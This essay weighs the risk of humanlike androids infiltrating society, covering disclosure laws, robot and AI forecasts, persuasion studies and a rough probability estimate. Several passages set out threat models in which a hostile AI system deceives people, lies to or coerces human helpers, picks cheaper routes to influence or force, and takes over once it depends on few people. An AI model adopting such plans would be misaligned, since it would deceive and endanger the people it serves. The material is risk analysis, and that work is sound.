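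Which cue matters when a robot interacts with animals depends on the species. *Beyond Bio-Inspired Robotics* lists appearance, movement, scent and touch, and warns that experiments with robots and animals often give inconsistent results. According to *The hybrid bio-robotic swarm as a powerful tool for collective motion research*, these experiments are also rare and usually involve only one or a few robots.

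These results don't carry over directly to humans. A cockroach group accepts anything that smells right and behaves roughly like a cockroach, whereas people judge by sight, sound, touch and conversation together. People also recognise individuals, so a machine posing as a human would need a name, a past and an explanation for being there. The robot cockroaches needed none of these, and they had to pass as cockroaches for only three hours.

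Accepting a robot is also different from being deceived by it. The experiments measured whether animals stayed near a robot or followed it, and nobody knows what, if anything, the cockroaches took it to be. People can be fond of a machine and take its advice while knowing that it is a machine. The cockroach finding most likely to apply to humans is that a minority can shift a group's decision by taking part in it, and a machine might not need to pass as human to do that.

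### Rules against posing as a person

Several writers have proposed banning machines that pass as human. In *Turing's Red Flag* (2015), the AI researcher Toby Walsh proposed a "Turing Red Flag" law that would require designers to make an autonomous system unlikely to be mistaken for anything else. The system would also have to identify itself at the start of every interaction, even with another machine. Walsh took the name from a British law of 1865 that required someone to walk in front of every motor vehicle with a red flag. He thought that law was too strict but agreed with its aim of warning people about an unfamiliar technology.

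This proposal clearly covers physical robots. Walsh's main example is the self-driving car, which might carry special number plates or a flashing magenta light. Walsh also cites a Californian law that required toy guns on public display to be transparent or brightly coloured, so that police officers would not mistake them for real ones. The first part of the proposal would forbid building an android that was likely to pass as human, even if it identified itself as a machine.

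Walsh accepts that the law would get in the way of Turing tests, and that robots that seemed human might make better carers and companions for old people. *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022) also notes the conflict with Turing's game, which rewards what the law would prohibit. Walsh answers the objection that such a law is premature by arguing that people credit machines with abilities they don't have, so machines will fool people long before they can act like people. A society could repeal the law once it had got used to the machines, as Britain did with its red flag requirement in 1896.

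The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued for harsher measures in a May 2023 essay in *The Atlantic*, which Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes at length. He compared machines that pose as people to forged money and wanted to outlaw both making "counterfeit people" and passing them along. He mainly feared a loss of trust. Democracy depends on informed consent, but if citizens can't tell who is real, whoever controls the counterfeits can manipulate them, or the citizens may stop paying attention. He also warned that, unlike nuclear bombs, "these weapons can reproduce".

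Dennett was writing about digital environments, where reproduction means copying software, so the essay is further from the infiltration scenario than that phrase suggests. The proposed remedy is a hidden watermark that phones, computers and televisions would detect and warn the user about, much as a pattern on banknotes helps protect them from forgery. A ban on making counterfeit people could in principle cover androids, but an on-screen watermark would not help someone recognize an android in person.

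Some readers of Daily Nous thought that Dennett's proposal conflicted with his own philosophy, which holds that something has beliefs to the extent that treating it as a believer helps to predict what it does. They asked what makes a machine counterfeit if it is useful to treat it as a person. Another reader answered that Dennett had never equated being a person with having beliefs, so a machine might have beliefs of a sort and still be a fake person. Three years after the essay, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said in *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans* that the case for such a law in the United States had become even stronger.

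The European Union already has a milder rule. Article 50 of its AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people to design them so that those people know, by the start of the first interaction, that they are dealing with AI. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026) confirms that the duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July postponed other parts of the Act but, according to Cobalt, kept this date.

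The disclosure duty covers physical robots. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2026) names humanoid robots as an example and counts physical exchanges as interaction. A company may leave out the notice only if an average person would have almost no doubt that they were dealing with a machine. This exception is less likely to apply when the machinery is hidden or the imitation is faithful. A robot pet that closely resembles a real animal does not qualify, so a convincing android shouldn't either. The system must also disclose what it is when someone asks.

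The European rule is still narrower than Walsh's. It allows an android to look fully human as long as the people it interacts with are told it is a machine. People who only see it in the street are probably not interacting with it, so they wouldn't have to be told. Systems used only for scientific research are exempt, as are some used for law enforcement, such as the European Commission's example of an AI undercover agent. The rule would also not apply to robots in a hidden factory if they never dealt with people.

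A law requiring androids to disclose that they are machines could help even though anyone building infiltrators would break it. If honest makers all follow it, an android that claims to be human is suspicious for that reason alone, and investigators have grounds to seize it before it does any other harm.

Proof-of-personhood schemes instead ask people to prove that they are human and, in some versions, that they have not already signed up. The oldest widely used version is the CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites have used since about 2000 to keep programs out. Epstein and colleagues describe how the puzzles became more demanding as AI improved. Newer schemes rely on physical traits. The company behind World, for example, scans people's irises with a device called the Orb and gives each person a digital credential to use online.

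To get such a credential, an android would have to present its eyes to a camera at close range, which is a much harder test than a puzzle. After that, the credential is evidence only that a human once enrolled, because using it involves no further check of the user's body. Most face-to-face meetings don't require it at all. The European Commission suggests using digital identity wallets for the opposite purpose, so that AI agents can prove which machine they are and what they are allowed to do.

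## How likely the scenario is and how it ranks among catastrophic risks

No published forecast seems to cover the whole scenario. Forecasters have estimated when individual parts of it might arrive, and their dates are decades apart.

### What forecasters have estimated

The best-known forecast is from Metaculus' *When will a humanoid robot be created that the general public judges* (2023), a question on a public forecasting website about when the public will consider a humanoid robot indistinguishable from humans. When the question had 63 forecasters, the median estimate was February 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2037 and a quarter after 2073, including 13.2% after 2100. By the time three more people had joined, the median had moved six and a half years to August 2056, so the exact date deserves little weight.

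One expensive prototype would presumably be enough to settle the question, even if nobody could make a second one.

In *Human—Android Interaction in the Near and Distant Future*, Roese and Amir (2009), a psychologist and an AI researcher, speculated about how sophisticated androids would be in fifty years, or around 2059, and considered the psychological obstacles to making one that nobody could tell from a person. That date is close to the Metaculus median, but they chose fifty years as a horizon and did not predict that androids would pass as human by then. Hiroshi Ishiguro thought androids would never pass as human.

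Other forecasts are about sales and production. As of October 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus (2024) was that American consumers would be able to buy Tesla's humanoid robot by May 2029. Forecasters also gave an 18% chance that Tesla would mass-produce humanoids by the end of 2027. Neither forecast requires the robot to have a humanlike face.

None of these forecasts covers self-replication. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* comes closest. It is a debate between Ajeya Cotra of METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee. They discuss "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI systems with enough robots, mines, power stations and chip plants to keep growing in number if every human died. That amounts to full closure for a whole machine economy. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a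 10% chance within twenty years, with a median estimate of fifty years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

Self-sufficiency is a much higher standard than the infiltration scenario needs, because a hidden factory could buy its chips and motors from human companies. Self-sufficient machines also wouldn't need to pass as human. The debate about self-sufficiency is therefore useful here mainly for its arguments about how fast robots could improve and multiply.

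### The case for an earlier date

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. As recently as August 2026, even the most bullish of them gave only a 50% chance of reaching this point before 2029.

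An estimate by METR was the biggest reason Lifland and colleagues changed their minds. METR judged that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have been surprising. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. They wrote the update quickly and say it may contain errors, but they doubt that any would change the main conclusion.

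These milestones concern thinking, and the group did not forecast robots. But white-collar work includes designing motors, writing control software and negotiating with suppliers. If the forecast is right, AI systems could soon do skilled robot design, and the number of such designers could depend on how many computers are available to run them.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, takes the argument from design to manufacturing. An AI that could do every remote job could also operate a robot, Binder argues, since people have done skilled physical work through remote-controlled machines since the late 1940s. The robots would pay for themselves quickly. If a $30,000 robot works around the clock and replaces one worker who costs $30 an hour, then

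$30,000 ÷ $30 per hour = 1,000 hours

or about six weeks.

Binder then used the US government's tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. Part of the method comes from von Neumann. If the economy put all its output into growth, it would double about once a year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. If it reinvested only half, it would double every twenty months. The calculation assumes AI that can replace human labour, but no new technology or superintelligence.

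Starting from today's economy would be slower, because few of the necessary robots and machine tools exist. Even so, Binder expects robot production to rise to tens of millions within a few years of such AI arriving. Manufacturers are now shipping humanoid robots at a rate of roughly 50,000 a year, so reaching 20 million would take a 400-fold increase. The time needed is

years = log(400) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

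The slowest of the three rates in the table is for launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, calculates that the number of launches grew by 38% a year for eight years, which he considers very fast for a complex technology.

| Growth each year | Where the rate comes from | Years to reach 20 million robots a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | Humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 | 4.3 |
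| Twofold | Binder's automated economy | 8.6 |
| 1.38-fold | Falcon 9 launches | 18.6 |

Fourfold growth is much easier from a small base, so the growth in the first row is probably too fast to last without the kind of AI that Binder assumes.

### What could slow it down

Some physical tests take a fixed amount of time. A laboratory with a thousand test rigs can try a thousand kinds of artificial skin at once, but it still needs a year to see how they look after a year's use. Heat and heavy loads can speed up wear, and simulation can rule out bad designs, but neither fully replaces the full-length test. An android meant to live among people for a decade would need long-term test results for many of its parts.

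Rodney Brooks, a roboticist with fifty years in the field, expects robots' usable dexterity to remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He also thinks walking humanoids will stay too dangerous to be close to people unless engineers invent new kinds of mechanical system. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he writes that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations. For an idea that is new in 2026, that means a demonstration between 2036 and 2046, earlier than the Metaculus median, though a product would take longer.

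Brooks also expects robot prices to fall eventually by perhaps a factor of four, far less than computing prices have (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). This is only a weak reason to think infiltration unlikely, because a hostile state could afford DroidUp's walking android, Moya, at $173,000, even without the fourfold cut that would bring it to about $43,000.

Today's humanoid robots are still very limited, according to the Reuters special report *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026). Reuters visited a centre in Liuzhou, China, where trainers wearing headsets guide robots through jobs such as sorting crates and making coffee. A novice trainer may need 300 attempts to get one usable movement, and an experienced one 50. The robots struggle whenever a job departs from its routine. Tang Wenbin, who runs a Chinese robotics company, described much of what the industry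 shows as "dancing disguised as working".

But the executives and researchers whom Reuters interviewed mostly blamed the robots' lack of intelligence and thought well of Chinese hardware. If they are right, the problem is one that Lifland and colleagues expect AI to solve soon. Cotra also leans towards thinking that bad "brains" hold humanoids back more than bad bodies do. Brooks and Lee think the bodies are a serious problem too, and this disagreement explains much of the gap between the forecasts.

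Lee's main worry about the robots' bodies is repair. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is useless for most jobs, however clever its software. Lee also notes that the small delivery robots he saw on a university campus seemed to work well and needed no great breakthrough, yet six years later they were still not everywhere. Chip plants are another difficulty, because much of what their staff know about particular machines is not in any textbook.

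Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI on the work of chip-plant staff, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could learn an unfamiliar job by doing it badly at first and experimenting. Binder adds that a few jobs machines can't do would not stop growth for long. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. Minerals would not run short soon either, since mining makes up only about 1% of output.

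These are good answers to doubts about rapid industrial growth but much weaker arguments for androids. Binder's case relies on robots not having to resemble humans. A factory can replace a hand with a simple gripper, bolt a tool straight onto an arm, or redesign a machine so that clumsy robots can use it. Lee similarly concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if the world's machines had bigger knobs. The builder of an infiltrator cannot make these substitutions, because the machine has to look human. Automated factories could therefore produce tens of millions of robots without bringing anyone much closer to making a face that stays convincing throughout a meal.

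The best reply is that AI systems that do research could also work on android faces. If there were millions of these systems, even a minor project could get more expert attention than android research has had in its entire history. It therefore seems quite possible that a laboratory will have a convincing android in the late 2030s, and anyone who accepts even half of what Lifland and colleagues predict would think the Metaculus median is late. Whether anyone would then secretly build thousands of these androids depends on what the builders would gain.

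### What a disguise would be for

A hostile state or AI system could influence people more cheaply without using humanlike machines. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI systems and people changed participants' views on British policy issues in typed conversations. Participants were not told whether their partner was an AI or a person. AI shifted opinions by 8.2 percentage points more than ordinary online workers did, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 4.6 more than elite debaters, some of them world champions. AI also persuaded people to give an average of 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than canvassers who specialised in fundraising did.

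The AI seems to have been more persuasive than the debaters mainly because it gave more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and started almost at once, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Participants rated the slowed-down AI 7.5 points more humanlike on a 100-point scale, but it persuaded them less.

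An android would have a similar handicap. At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, it would take about two minutes to say 294 words, and few people would listen that long every time they asked a question. An android could also talk to only one person or small group at a time, while a chatbot can hold thousands of conversations at once. The typed conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, so an android that talked for sixteen hours without a break would get through 68 of them a day.

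The experiments leave open the possibility that a humanlike body would make a machine more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test face-to-face persuasion, where personal standing and rapport may matter more, and they note that people might be more persuasive with those who already know and trust them. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A friend who is present every week might have more lasting influence, though a chatbot can also write every week.

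A hostile system could hire or deceive people to do physical work. Lee imagines an AI running a society through people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions, much like echoborgs. Lee thinks this would be technically possible at least a decade before robots could replace those people. Cotra worries that once an AI economy needs only a few hundred or a few thousand people to keep running, a small number of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough for a takeover.

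Undisguised robots would suit many of the remaining jobs. Binder expects an automated economy to outproduce its rivals in every kind of weapon, from shells to drones, and none of these has to look human. Ordinary robots may also become so common in shops, warehouses and homes that they attract no attention. A hostile system that took control of them would already have machines inside those buildings.

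| Aim | Simpler route | What a disguised body would add |
|---|---|---|
| Change many people's opinions | Chatbots and false online identities | Very little, since it can talk to only a few people at a time |
| Steal money or secrets remotely | Fraud by text, voice or video | Almost nothing |
| Enter a guarded building | Pay, trick or blackmail someone with a pass | An agent that obeys, but one that a search would expose |
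| Use force | Drones and ordinary robots | Surprise at close range |
| Run factories without people | Industrial robots | Nothing |

### When a disguise would still matter

The strongest reason to prefer an android to a human agent is loyalty. A paid agent can confess, change sides or talk too much, and the risk grows with the number of agents and with how horrific the plan is. An AI that meant to kill most of humanity could hardly tell its human helpers its goal. It could lie to them, but someone who carries out enough of a plan may work out its purpose.

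A disguise would also be useful if a hostile system needed someone physically present but could not find a suitable person, such as a double of a particular official or an attacker who would not hesitate to die. Both uses need only one android and a fairly short deception, so neither requires self-replication. Passing off a figure in a parked car or at the back of a crowd as human would be easier still, and might be possible with today's technology.

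Better online security could make humanlike bodies more useful to a hostile AI. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that persuasive AI still has to reach its targets, and that authentication systems restrict access to many platforms. If people came to distrust everything on a screen and did important business only in person, a hostile AI would lose much of its advantage. It could use an android to regain it, though hiring a person would usually be easier.

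Another reason not to rank infiltration highly is that an AI capable of it could already do enormous harm through computers, weapons or human agents. To infiltrate human populations, it would have to run secret factories, earn or steal a great deal of money, forge thousands of identities and deceive officials for years. Such an AI might add androids to a larger plan, but it would seldom have to wait for them before causing harm.

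The chance of the scenario therefore depends on motive as well as technology:

P(catastrophe) = P(possible) × P(someone tries it | possible) × P(it succeeds | tried)

If there is a 70% chance that a network could make convincing androids and set up new factories by 2056, a 2% chance that anyone would then try large-scale infiltration, and a 10% chance that the attempt would stay hidden long enough to cause a catastrophe, the total probability is about 0.14%. The last two figures are guesses, and a reasonable estimate could be ten times higher or lower. Faster progress in AI and robotics alone can't raise the total much, because the first figure is already high. As a separate cause of catastrophe, infiltration should rank well below AI-assisted manipulation and automated weapons, which both need less new technology and would be more useful to an attacker.

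### Whether anyone has to build them

Deborah Johnson, an emeritus professor of applied ethics at the University of Virginia, rejects the assumption that robots indistinguishable from humans are inevitable. In *What Should We Make of Humanoid Robots?*, she argues that social as well as technical factors shape a technology, and that public reaction has stopped or redirected several, including human cloning, biological weapons, genetically modified food and nuclear power.

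Binder doubts that societies could hold back automation in this way. If one country banned robots, another would get rich by allowing them, and sooner or later "someone would say yes". This is a serious objection to banning robots in general, but a society could forbid only androids that pass as human and give up very little of that wealth, because most of the money is in work that doesn't require a human face. Oxford Economics questions even the business case for the humanoid shape, since robots need not look like people to be useful. XPENG made its IRON robot look less human when it prepared for mass production.

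Companionship is the main exception, because buyers of companion androids may well want them to be as lifelike as possible. Johnson names care for old people as one of the most discussed uses. A ban would be a real loss for these customers, and companies would press for exemptions.

A ban would not restrain a hostile state either. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that outlawed such weapons. Public rejection could still make infiltration harder, because without a thriving legal industry selling artificial skin, eyes and facial motors, a secret builder would have to develop them alone.

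### Two dangers that don't need the rest of the story

Chatbots have already passed for people in text, so the dangers of impersonation don't depend on self-replication or androids. Participants in the persuasion experiments were also poor at noticing false information. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend less on the audience than on those who build and deploy the AI. Rules about disclosure and identity therefore deserve attention now.

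Rapid growth in robot production could be dangerous even if none of the robots looked human. In an economy that doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead would have four times its rival's output. Binder also worries that a government with automated factories and weapons might not need its citizens as taxpayers or soldiers. Governments have long needed them in both roles, which gives citizens some power over their governments.

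Cotra suggests tracking how many people it takes to keep AI systems and their supply chains running. She guesses that it takes tens of millions today. That number would be a better warning sign than the realism of an android's face, because an AI system that no longer depended on people would have less to lose by harming them.
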